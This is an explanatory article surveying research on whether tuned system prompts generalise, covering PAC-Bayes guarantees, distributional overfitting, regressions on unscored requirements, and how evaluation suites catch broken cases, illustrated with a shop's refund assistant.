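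In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to make the argument work with fewer examples. They note that below about 1,000 examples, the earlier method's guarantees are empty because they allow an error rate above 100%. They improve the prior by giving the language model a sentence explaining that the prompt is for detecting hate speech before it computes the prompt's probability. This made the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" about 300,000 times more probable, which greatly reduced its penalty in the error bound.

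With about 160 examples and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the researchers' best guarantee was that the prompt's error would be at most 46.8%. Its actual test error was 11.2%. On a yes-or-no task, a limit of 46.8% is hardly better than guessing, as the researchers more or less acknowledge, but it is a real improvement on a limit above 100%.

Their experiment also illustrates the complexity penalty for a longer prompt. When the program minimised the PAC-Bayes bound, it chose "Is this hate speech?", which had a penalty of 17. When it maximised accuracy instead, it produced a 30-word question about prejudice, group characteristics and intent to cause harm, with a penalty of 83. The longer prompt had a lower error rate on the tuning examples (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher one on the test set (14.1% against 11.2%). The theory predicts this pattern, but the 95% confidence intervals for the test errors overlap,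 so the difference may be due to chance. With 1,000 tuning examples, Akinwande and colleagues' formula would guarantee that the error rate on new cases exceeds the tuning error rate by no more than about 12 points for the short prompt and 22 for the long one.

With very few examples, preferring natural wording isn't enough to prevent overfitting. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, tuned prompts for 24 small language tasks, using six examples for each. Their program searched for prompts that made the correct answers likely and that also scored as natural under a language model. Average test accuracy rose from 60.04% to 63.23%, with gains on 13 tasks and losses on 9. On a task of picking out the animals from a list of words, accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. Tuning had added a rule about length to the prompt, which presumably suited the six examples but not the test. On another task, the tuned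 prompt referred to a "selected SMS" instead of an "input sentence", and accuracy fell from 33% to 14%.

The guarantees also depend on assumptions that a developer may not meet. The examples must be a random sample of the messages that the prompt will later receive, so a PAC-Bayes bound doesn't cover other kinds of input. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a tuned prompt can get worse on such inputs even while it does well on held-out examples from the original source. The prior must not depend on the examples used to measure the error. The model also must not have seen the tuning examples during its own training. Akinwande and colleagues could not rule out that CLIP had seen them, because its training data isn't public.

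The argument also doesn't show that prompts can't memorise. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a guarantee covering every possible model and every kind of data requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the theorem implies that someone could build a model in which a suitable ten-token prompt gets 24 examples right and nearly everything else wrong. Nobody builds real models for that purpose, and a real model would need a much longer prompt to store 24 answers. But system prompts often have room for that much text, as the answer key in Lumer and colleagues' experiment shows.

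Prompt length is the main obstacle to applying the PAC-Bayes argument to a product like the shop's assistant. If each word adds as much to the bound's complexity term as in Madras and colleagues' 30-word question, a 500-word system prompt has a complexity term of about 1,400. Reducing the margin to 10 points would then take about 70,000 examples. The real number may be lower, since the later words of a long text are often easier to predict, but it would still be far more than most developers have. A fresh held-out set gives the same margin with about 200 examples, however long the prompt is.

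## Do tuned prompts hold up on inputs unlike the tuning examples?

Tuning can make a prompt worse on kinds of input that neither the development set nor the held-out set contains. Suppose the online shop's developer tunes the refund prompt on last winter's tickets, which all came from buyers, and adds the line "Always ask for the order number first." The score rises on both the development and held-out tickets, because buyers have an order number. But when someone who received the lamp as a present writes in, the assistant asks for a number they don't have. With the old prompt, it might have looked up the order by delivery address. The rule does help buyers, so luck and memorised answers don't explain this failure, and testing on more of last winter's tickets wouldn't reveal it.

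*TextReg* calls this problem *prompt distributional overfitting*. A distribution here means the mix of inputs that a prompt receives.

### Measuring the gap

*TextReg* defines the *generalisation gap* of a prompt p on a new distribution D′ as

Δ(p; D′) = L<sub>D′</sub>(p) − L<sub>train</sub>(p),

where L is the average loss. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the loss is the error rate. A prompt that gets 10% of its training examples wrong and 35% of the new inputs wrong has a gap of 25 percentage points. Distributional overfitting happens when tuning lowers the training loss but widens the gap.

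A prompt can meet this definition and still improve on both kinds of input. If the error rates before tuning were 20% and 40%, the gap grew from 20 points to 25, but the tuned prompt makes fewer mistakes on both. The unfamiliar inputs may also be harder with any prompt. To find out whether tuning did harm, a developer has to run the original and tuned prompts on the same unfamiliar inputs.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines "generalization gap" differently, as a tuned prompt's score on the *validation set* minus its score on the test set. The validation set contains the examples an optimiser uses to choose between prompts. These usually come from the same source as the test examples, so a small gap by this definition is weak evidence that a prompt will hold up on unfamiliar inputs.

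### Long prompts with narrow rules

According to *TextReg*, tuned prompts fail on new inputs because they grow long and fill up with rules that suit only a few cases. Its example is a task of counting objects. A broad rule tells the model to list every item before giving the total. A narrow rule tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables rather than fruits. The *scope* of a rule, between 0 and 1, is its average relevance to the inputs the prompt should handle. The paper then defines a prompt's inefficiency as

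I(p) = (number of tokens) × (1 − average scope of the rules).

A 100-token prompt with four rules that apply to every input has an inefficiency of 0. Adding a 20-token rule about tomatoes with a scope of 0.05 lowers the average scope to 0.81, so the inefficiency becomes 120 × (1 − 0.81), or about 23.

This formula treats a useless narrow rule and an essential one alike. The shop's $100 rule has a low scope, but deleting it would be expensive. Nobody can calculate the scope exactly either, since that would require knowing every input the prompt will receive. The TextReg program therefore measures the prompt's length and asks a language model whether the latest edit made the rules narrower, instead of computing I(p).

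The program extends an approach used by TextGrad, an older optimiser in which a language model criticises wrong answers and then rewrites the prompt to address the criticism. TextReg adds three stages:

1. It filters the feedback. A model sorts each criticism into a general improvement, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and discards the last two kinds. It also keeps a count of how often each accepted rule has come up, and a criticism that matches a frequent rule is more likely to survive. The model removes names and numbers from whatever it keeps.
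2. It checks the edit. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, the program asks for it to be shortened. If the rules have become narrower, it asks for broader ones.
3. It rewrites the prompt using both the criticism and these requests. If they conflict, fixing the error takes priority.

Applied to the shop, the filter might well throw out the complaint about the smashed lamp, unless other customers had made similar complaints.

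### From three objects to seven

To test the program, the researchers tuned prompts on three tasks: working out the order of three objects from clues, tracking three objects as people swap them, and solving school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. They tuned each prompt on 36 training examples and repeated the process four times. They then tested the prompts on puzzles with five and seven objects and on two other arithmetic collections, SVAMP and MultiArith.

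TextGrad looked best on held-out puzzles with three objects. Its prompts raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2% on deduction and from 84.5% to 89.8% on tracking, while TextReg reached 91.5% and 86.0%. The results on the new inputs were different, as the table shows. Accuracy is averaged over four models with at most 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

| New inputs | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
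|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 56.9% |
| Deduction, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| SVAMP | 87.4% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| MultiArith | 95.6% | 93.3% | 95.7% |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the untuned prompt on deduction and arithmetic, but better on tracking. The differences were larger for some models. On five-object deduction, Llama-3-8B scored 42.1% with TextGrad's prompts and 52.6% with the untuned prompt. On the two tracking tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11 and 18 points higher with TextGrad's prompts. Across all 24 combinations of model and test, TextGrad's prompts scored lower than the untuned prompt in 14, higher in 7 and the same in 3, though six of the 14 drops were smaller than a point. TextReg's prompts scored lower than the untuned prompt in only two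 combinations, both on arithmetic with Phi-3.5-mini.

The larger puzzles explain only part of TextGrad's losses, because the prompts also had to work with models other than Qwen2.5-7B, which had answered the questions during tuning. When the researchers tuned the tracking prompts with Llama-3-8B itself, TextGrad's accuracy on seven objects rose from 38.0% to 47.6%, and TextReg's lead fell from 10.3 points to 3.2. Changing models doesn't always lower accuracy this much. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts with the small Qwen3 8B and moved them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, where they raised the average score on six tasks by 9 points.

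TextReg also used more computation than TextGrad, calling the model that revises the prompt 174 times compared with 84. When the researchers gave TextGrad 180 calls by letting it choose the best of eight rewrites at every step, TextReg's lead on the four puzzle tests shrank from 5.4–9.0 points to 0.5–5.4 points. On deduction, TextGrad's prompts now did about as well as the plain prompt.

Length alone doesn't seem to explain the remaining difference. Over 12 steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351, and accuracy on seven-object puzzles with two of the models fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens, with 47.0% accuracy. But REVOLVE, a related optimiser, produced shorter prompts of 131 tokens and reached only 43.9%. TextGrad with a simple length penalty also scored lower than TextReg on all four puzzle tests. These results fit the idea that narrow rules reduce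 accuracy, but nobody measured the scope of the rules, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Experiments on small models can show that a prompt may win on held-out examples from the tuning source but do worse than no tuning on related inputs. They can't show how often this happens with the strongest models, which probably solve these puzzles with almost any sensible prompt. The researchers also tried the tuned prompts on one larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On seven-object tracking, TextGrad's prompt scored 95.0% and TextReg's scored 96.5%. TextReg's largest lead on the four puzzle tests was 2.2 points. The comparison left out the plain prompt, so it can't show whether tuning helped or hurt. Solving a puzzle with one right answer is also much simpler than applying a refund policy, which may require a dozen narrow rules in the prompt.

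### Different reviews, different answers

Larger puzzles are harder versions of the tuning task. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead studied changes in subject matter, such as moving from restaurant reviews to product reviews. They used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and APE, an optimiser that has a model infer candidate instructions from examples and keeps the highest-scoring one.

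Their method avoids the problem that some datasets are harder than others. They took two prompts, one tuned on the test dataset's own kind of examples and one tuned on another dataset for the same task, and ran both on the same test questions. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs:

| Test questions | Other dataset used for tuning | Score with that prompt | Score with the dataset's own prompt |
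|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Flipkart reviews | 69.1 | 79.7 |
| Flipkart reviews | Yelp reviews | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| DROP, answers in words | DROP, numerical answers | 20.1 | 63.1 |
| DROP, numerical answers | DROP, answers in words | 57.7 | 51.9 |
| SocialIQA | OpenbookQA | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| ANLI | MNLI | 45.4 | 46.0 |

The largest loss was on DROP, a reading test. Prompts tuned on questions with numerical answers did very badly when the answer was a phrase from the text, probably because they included an instruction to give a number, which would work for every tuning example. Prompts tuned on questions with answers in words did better on numerical questions than the prompts tuned on them. On ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, tuning on an easier collection barely lowered performance.

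It is hard to predict which prompts will transfer. Prompts for reviews tended to transfer best between datasets with similar wording and similar proportions of positive and negative opinions, but Li and colleagues found that these measures didn't explain the results for every task. Varied tuning examples may help. Prompts tuned on OpenbookQA did well on other common-sense questions, and its wording was the most varied of the three common-sense datasets. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) looked at about 20,000 records from prompt optimisers and found that the same kinds of edit were associated with gains on some groups of tasks and losses on others. The study is observational, so other differences between the prompts may explain part of this pattern.

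The transferred prompts had mixed results against a simple handwritten prompt, as TextGrad's did on the puzzles. On OpenbookQA, a prompt tuned on SocialIQA scored 71.2%, compared with 60.0% for the handwritten one. On DROP questions with answers in words, the prompt tuned on numbers scored 20.1, compared with 37.1 for the handwritten one.

Li and colleagues propose a method for developers who have new inputs but no correct answers for them. Several prompts are used to label the new inputs, the program keeps the inputs that get the same label from enough of the prompts, and the optimiser tunes on the old and new examples together. This raised the score on OpenbookQA from 71.2% to 78.7%, close to the 80.1% of a prompt tuned on real OpenbookQA answers. On DROP, the method reached only 27.7, still below the handwritten prompt. The prompts had produced the same wrong answers there, and only 3.7%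 of the labels that passed the filter were exactly right.

Another approach is to tune for the worst case. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for the prompt whose lowest average score is highest across a set of distributions close to the one that supplied the tuning examples. This could protect the shop in a month when damaged parcels become much more common. It is less likely to help with the gift recipient, because under many common measures of closeness, a nearby distribution can change how often each kind of message appears but can't contain a kind that the original lacks.

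### Behaviour that the score ignores

Tuned prompts can also fail requirements that the optimiser never scores. In their experiments with lists of 19 requirements, Yang and colleagues compared optimisers using Llama 3.3 70B, including two general-purpose ones. OpenAI's rewrites a prompt without running it, while COPRO tests each new version and gives the outputs an overall mark from 1 to 10. These two raised the share of requirements met by an average of 2.8 points on explaining code and describing products, but lowered it by 1.1 points on travel advice.

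The researchers then changed COPRO's score to the share of requirements met, including those the prompt didn't mention. They also built the program that searches for a good subset of requirements to state. These two optimisers improved results on all three tasks, by 4.8 points on average, but the gain on travel advice was under one point. The test inputs also came from the same sources as the training inputs.

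Han and Kim (2026) tested both problems together in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* They used HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. The starting prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to reply only with a JSON object, cite the paragraphs it used, and answer "UNANSWERABLE" if they didn't contain the answer. Three optimisers then rewrote the prompt to get more answers exactly right, which was the only thing scored. All the tuning questions were answerable, but the researchers made a third of the test questions unanswerable by removing the evidence.

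An optimiser might therefore have produced a prompt that made the model answer everything, and at first the results looked that way. With GEPA's prompts, the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised fell from 89.3% to 32.7%. But the researchers had limited each reply to 200 tokens, and the tuned prompts led the model to reason at length before writing the JSON. Many replies hit the limit before reaching an answer. Han and Kim ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

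| | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact answers, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, 200 tokens | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, 1,024 tokens | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

With enough room, the tuned prompts handled unanswerable questions about as well as the starting prompt, although the tuning examples included none. On a second dataset, SQuAD 2.0, they did slightly better than the starting prompt. This is good evidence that tuning on a narrow set of examples doesn't always damage behaviour on other inputs.

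Replies to the tuned prompts broke the rule about replying only with JSON, even though nearly all of those prompts still included it. With the larger limit, between 26% and 62% of replies began with reasoning, compared with 3% for the starting prompt. Replies to the starting prompt broke the rule too, but mostly by putting formatting marks around the JSON, which software can easily strip. Whether the reasoning causes trouble depends on the program that reads the reply. The grader didn't count it as an error because it accepted JSON anywhere in the text.

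Optimisers are also hard to rank. Agrawal and colleagues found that MIPROv2, which uses past scores to decide which instructions to try next, gained nothing on HotpotQA when it could change only the instructions, while GEPA gained 31 points with the same model, GPT-4.1 Mini. In Han and Kim's test with the larger limit, MIPROv2 gained 45 points and finished slightly ahead of GEPA. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different models and only Agrawal and colleagues required the system to search for the relevant paragraphs.

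### Rejecting edits that break solved cases

Many optimisers will accept an edit even if it breaks a case the old prompt solved. GEPA tries each new prompt on a small batch of training examples and accepts it if the average score goes up, even if some examples in the batch got worse. It then scores the accepted prompt on the validation set. The model that writes the edits has no access to the validation questions, so it can't copy their answers into the prompt.

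GEPA offers some protection for unusual cases. It records which prompts score highest on each validation example and picks the next prompt to edit from these. A prompt that is mediocre overall can therefore stay in the pool and be improved if it is the only one to solve a particular case. In a comparison on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this method gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, while always editing the prompt with the best average gained 6.1. However, GEPA ultimately returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set, which may fail the unusual case.

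Other optimisers, including *SEPO* and one built by Mitra and Mahmud, give the model information about what broke. After each edit, Mitra and Mahmud's program lists the cases that became right or wrong. In five runs on the hearsay task, an average of 3.1 training examples changed in this way per round with the list and 5.2 without it. But test accuracy fell by more than 5 points either way. The program doesn't reject edits that lower the score, although it normally returns the version with the highest validation accuracy.

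In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) use broken cases to write the prompt itself. They ran small models on programming tasks with and without step-by-step thinking. A larger model then turned the cases that thinking fixed into advice, and the cases it broke into "guard" instructions, such as a warning not to change the required output format. When choosing the final prompt, they counted newly broken cases only to settle ties between prompts with the same pass rate.

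Han and Kim tried a gate that rejected a tuned prompt if it broke any unscored requirement more often than it fixed it on the validation examples. On HotpotQA with the 200-token limit, the gate rejected all 21 candidates and kept the starting prompt, which lost the whole gain in accuracy. On SQuAD 2.0, it accepted a tuned prompt in five of nine runs. Average accuracy there was between 50% and 61%, compared with 35% for the starting prompt and between 72% and 78% without the gate.

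The HotpotQA rejections were reasonable in one sense, since those prompts left many replies without an answer. But a longer token limit would have solved that problem and kept the gain, and counting violations alone can't reveal that fix. The gate was also so strict that it could reject a prompt by chance. In three runs, the starting prompt failed when the researchers tested it against its own earlier results, because one or two answers had changed.

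Han and Kim also tried giving a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement. This reduced new violations by 28% to 69%, depending on the requirement, but lowered GEPA's accuracy by 6 points and TextGrad's by 14. MIPROv2 always returned the starting prompt. The gates were deliberately simple, so a more tolerant one might keep more of the accuracy gain.

Undoing part of an edit is an alternative to rejecting all of it. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that improves prompts. The agent found that a new version did worse because its narrower search command missed files that the original had caught. It went back to an earlier prompt and added only one sentence from the later work, which kept the useful part of the edit without the part that had caused the regression.

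Paying too much attention to one failure can cause regressions. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026), a language model adjusted simple controllers, including one that balances a pole on a moving cart. When the model saw the best, middle and worst attempts, it often treated the worst as typical and changed a controller that was working well. This explained 76.6% of the regressions in the pole task. The researchers got better results by showing the model a typical attempt along with overall statistics, and by keeping a revision only if it scored at least as well as the original. The model was adjusting numerical settings rather than prompts, but the shop's developer did much the same thing by writing a rule for every damaged item after seeing one smashed lamp.

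### Adding cases around each failure

An optimiser can't detect that a prompt has got worse on a kind of case missing from its examples. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) therefore adds training examples during tuning. When the validation score stops rising, its program, Forge, groups the recent failures by cause and has a model write four kinds of new case for each cause. A second model checks the cases before they enter the training set.

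In one of their examples, a question asked which actor had played Marty McFly and co-hosted a certain awards ceremony. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's official answer was his full name, Michael Andrew Fox, so the reply counted as wrong. An optimiser might respond with a rule to always give full names. Forge wrote these cases:

- A *positive* case also needs a full name, but for a different actor.
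- A *negative* case asks for the professional name of Whoopi Goldberg, so a full birth name would be wrong.
- A *boundary* case keeps the original clues about Fox but asks for the name he uses professionally.
- A *stress* case asks for the musician Prince's full name and adds articles about other people called Prince.

A rule to always give full names would fail the negative and boundary cases, which would push the optimiser towards a better one. The shop's developer could write similar cases by hand before changing the refund rule. A positive case might be a cracked vase reported after 41 days, and a negative one an undamaged vase returned after 41 days. The boundary cases would be damaged items costing just under and just over $100, and the item just over $100 would have exposed the problem with the $900 sofa.

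On eight benchmarks with the model Qwen3.5-35B, the average score was 55.7% with the starting prompt and 64.2% after ordinary prompt search. Adding new cases based on randomly chosen training examples lowered it to 62.4%. Basing them on the causes of failures instead raised it to 68.2%, and writing all four kinds of case raised it to 72.2%. GEPA reached 65.3% and MIPROv2 63.4%. When Yuan and Qian added Forge's cases to the training data of three other optimisers on three benchmarks, all nine scores rose, by between 2 and 9 points.

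These gains were measured on each benchmark's own test questions, so they don't show how the prompts would handle a different kind of input. Forge also builds its new cases around failures that have already occurred. It could turn the smashed lamp into a test with a $900 sofa, but it probably wouldn't produce a test where the customer has no order number unless something similar had already gone wrong.

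## How does an evaluation suite catch broken cases?

The shop's developer could write cases related to the smashed lamp, about vases and the $100 limit, then save them with their correct outcomes and rerun them whenever the prompt changes. The cases would then be part of an evaluation suite.

### One edit from start to finish

Before changing the prompt, the developer saves the lamp conversation as a test. The test contains the customer's message, the order record (a $60 lamp, delivered 41 days ago) and the right outcome: the assistant refunds $60, states the amount and doesn't involve a colleague. The old prompt should fail this test. If it passes, the test doesn't reproduce the problem.

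When developers write down the right outcome for a test case, they often find that nobody has decided what it is. The managers would pay for a lamp reported after 41 days, but the developer may not know whether they would pay after a year. Anthropic recommends writing tests on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so the developer has to ask the managers.

The next cases to add are near neighbours, which resemble the lamp case but fall outside the new rule. Besides the undamaged vase, the developer might add a crushed box with an intact lamp inside, a lamp the customer dropped a week after delivery, and a shopper who hasn't bought anything yet and asks what happens if an order arrives broken. All three mention damage, but none calls for a late refund.

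The developer then runs the old and new prompts on the whole suite, including questions that have nothing to do with refunds. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) likewise recommends that when developers add a module to an agent's prompt, they rerun the tests for all the other modules. None of the systems it surveyed did this. Testing every pair of modules would be impractical, since a library of 10,000 modules has about 50 million pairs.

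Suppose the suite now has 200 cases, and the new prompt fixes 14 and breaks 6, as in the earlier example. Sorting them by type of message gives this table (with invented figures):

| Type of message | Cases | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived damaged, refund up to $100 | 30 | 11 | 0 |
| Arrived damaged, refund above $100 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Not damaged, after 30 days | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Not damaged, within 30 days | 50 | 2 | 0 |
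| Everything else | 80 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the six broken cases are in one row, which suggests a common cause. The developer narrows the rule to "Refund items that arrived damaged even after 30 days, but still pass refunds above $100 to a colleague", and runs all 200 cases again. If only the undamaged item still fails, and in repeated runs it fails about equally often with both prompts, the developer can accept the edit. If every narrower version breaks something else, it may be better to reject the edit and send late damage claims to a person.

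*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument for grouping cases like this. A single failure is weak evidence of a regression when a system's outputs vary, and an overall score doesn't show which behaviour got worse. The paper recommends treating a change as a regression when the score falls for at least one group of related cases.

Real results show how much an overall score can hide. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several prompts on three suites of 30 cases each. One change added general rules to the user's prompt, and another added a longer, "improved" system prompt. These are the numbers of cases that a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, passed:

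| Suite | Original prompt | With general rules | With longer system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data as JSON | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering from documents, with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions on format and refusals | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The general rules barely changed the total, although they fixed at least 18 extraction cases and broke at least 17 citation cases. The longer system prompt raised the total by 15, but a company that depends on citations should probably have rejected it. With another model, Llama 3 8B, the general rules raised the citation score from 19 to 22, so developers can't assume an edit will have the same effect on a different model. Commey generated many of the cases from templates and ran each only once, but luck is very unlikely to explain the citation score's fall from 26 to 9.

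### Tests in both directions

If every test for a rule checks that the assistant applies it, a prompt that makes the assistant apply it everywhere will get a perfect score. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai. The team included questions where the model should search, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance between searching too much and too little took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests.

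Suppose that with prompt A the model correctly decides whether to search 90% of the time, whether or not a search is needed, and with prompt B it always searches. On 100 questions that need a search, A scores about 90 and B scores 100. On a set of 50 questions that need a search and 50 that don't, A still scores about 90, but B scores 50.

It is easy to write only half of such a pair. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a guide by two Google engineers, gives a sample test that checks whether an agent searches the web when asked about the weather in Mountain View. The test is sensible, but an agent that searched before every answer would also pass it.

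Automatically written suites have the same weakness. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated tests for simulated customer-service agents. They use the term *boundary* for the line between requests that an agent must treat differently. For example, a bank's agent may raise the cash-machine limit on a debit card only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. Testing both sides requires one customer who gives two correct details and another who gives only one. The program was designed to move tests across boundaries, but it covered both sides of only 13 of the 75 boundaries it tested for an airline's agent, and 7 of 77 for a telephone company's.

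### Parts of a suite

Anthropic separates capability tests from regression tests. *Capability tests* cover tasks that the assistant often fails, so their pass rate starts low, leaving room to improve. *Regression tests* cover tasks it already handles, so their pass rate should stay close to 100%. The developer can move the lamp test to the regression tests once the assistant passes it reliably. Keeping the scores separate stops gains on hard tasks from hiding new failures on old ones. Descript, which makes an AI video editor, runs one suite for quality and another for regressions.

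If each requirement in the lamp test has its own grader, the results show exactly what changed when an edit makes the assistant send the money without stating the amount. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible and using a separate model grader for each quality, with the option to answer "Unknown". It also advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, since agents often find valid routes that the test writer didn't expect.

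The developer should hold out some of the cases, perhaps 50 of the 200, and not read them while editing. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) automates this. One coding agent turns a written specification into tests, a second revises the prompt until it passes the visible ones, and hidden tests then check the result. Across 24 trials, 92% of the first versions succeeded, with an average hidden pass rate of 97%. When the requirements changed, only 58% succeeded and the hidden pass rate fell to 78%. The prompts kept most of the old behaviour, scoring 97% on a measure of regression safety, but handled the changed requirements less well on the hidden tests.

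TDAD also checks the suites. An agent writes plausible but faulty versions of the prompt, and the program counts how many the tests detect. The suites caught 86% to 100% of them. The shop's developer can do something similar with an ablation by deleting the $100 rule and running the suite. If nothing fails, either the assistant doesn't need the rule or the suite doesn't test it properly. Ablations can also help find which lines caused a regression, as with Claude Code's prompt.

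### CheckList and its successors

These methods come from ordinary software testing. In 2020, before most developers wrote prompts, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted them for language models. They argued that accuracy on held-out examples often overestimates how well a model works, and introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing specific abilities. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test, which the shop could use like this:

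- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples to check one behaviour. A customer reports that a $60 lamp arrived smashed yesterday, and the assistant should refund it.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the result, such as replacing "smashed" with "broken" or changing the customer's name.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should affect the result in a known way. Raising the price from $60 to $900 should turn a refund into a message to a colleague.

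An invariance test doesn't require the developer to know the right answer, but it also passes if the assistant wrongly refuses both customers. The directional test would have caught the sofa regression.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. In another, a company team found new bugs in a sentiment model it had already tested extensively. These studies show that structured testing helps people find existing bugs, but not that it prevents new ones.

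AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, uses a language model to suggest tests while a person guides the process. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs and helped them fix bugs without adding new ones. The second result is especially relevant to prompt brittleness, although those users were fixing models rather than system prompts.

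A successor, AdaTest++, arranges the tests in a tree of topics, suggests new topics and lets users mark an answer as "Not sure". *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) shows AdaTest++ testing a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In a topic about sanitation workers, the model failed four of the six tests by treating a job as something negative.

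More recent tools also generate tests for prompts. Lin and colleagues' program talks to an agent, collects the rules in the agent's explanations of its decisions, and turns them into tests. The tool in Lee and Kahng's *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) has the user explain why an answer was wrong, then generates three similar cases to check whether the explanation holds for them. It adds these cases to the suite and suggests a change to the prompt.

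### How many cases?

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which a small suite can detect. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a suite that runs after every change, and at least 100 for an early system. These are rules of thumb, but some arithmetic shows when each is reasonable.

If a regression affects a share r of all inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include none of them is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>:

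| Share of inputs affected | 20 cases | 50 cases | 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 47% |

Twenty random cases are enough to show that an edit has damaged a fifth of all replies, but they will probably include no example of a regression that affects 2% of them. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a week, that regression causes 200 bad replies a week.

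A suite that includes an affected case can still miss the problem if that case passes by chance. Suppose a prompt fix affects 2% of cases, and those cases now fail 40% of the time. A randomly chosen case then has a 0.8% chance of being affected and failing on a single run, so the developer would need about 370 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

Choosing cases deliberately can expose a rare failure with far fewer tests than random sampling. Ten tests with damaged items above $100 would almost certainly expose the sofa regression, even if only one customer in a thousand sends such a message. Random cases are still necessary to find problems that nobody has thought of.

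In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), suites of eight tests were too small to catch one kind of regression reliably. The paper's program used these suites to judge 600 edits to agents' skills, 300 of which were harmful. The harmful edits it missed were concentrated among those that narrowed a skill to the task that prompted the edit. Increasing each suite to 12 tests reduced the miss rate for these edits to 9%.

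Running more cases takes little time. Lee and Kahng's tool graded 50 replies in 3.4 seconds by sending 20 requests at once. Deciding on the right answers takes much longer. One of the five practitioners they interviewed said people on the team could review the outputs only about once a month.

### Rules that nobody tested

A suite reflects what its authors know about the product. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one policy passage in an agent's prompt so that it required different behaviour. They made eight such faulty versions of an airline's agent and eight of a shop's. They then counted how many faults each suite detected:

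| Method of writing the tests | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval, an earlier method | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Asking a model for tests directly | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT²'s suites were also the largest, with about 300 tests each, compared with around 80 to 130 for the others. So its better results don't necessarily mean its individual tests were better.

All three suites for the shop missed the same four faults. One of these faults changed the rule about transferring a customer to a human, much like the failure with the $900 sofa. All the methods used the same 24 exploratory conversations, which may explain why the suites missed the same faults. A more varied set of conversations might have helped more than another method of writing tests.

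Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem with Claude Code. Its word limits passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations revealed the damage. The company also recommends monitoring the live product, reading some conversations and collecting complaints. The first customer without an order number may still get a bad answer, but the developer can save that conversation so that later edits don't repeat the mistake.

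A suite can keep a fault in place if its author treats existing behaviour as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) studied tests that models wrote for changes to ordinary code. When the code contained a fault, the tests required the faulty behaviour in 8.4% to 16.9% of cases. When all the faults were combined in one codebase, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them at the end of the project's history. The shop could make the same mistake by letting a model write the expected answers from old conversations. The refusal to refund the lamp would then count as correct, and fixing it would look like a regression.

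### When the grader is wrong

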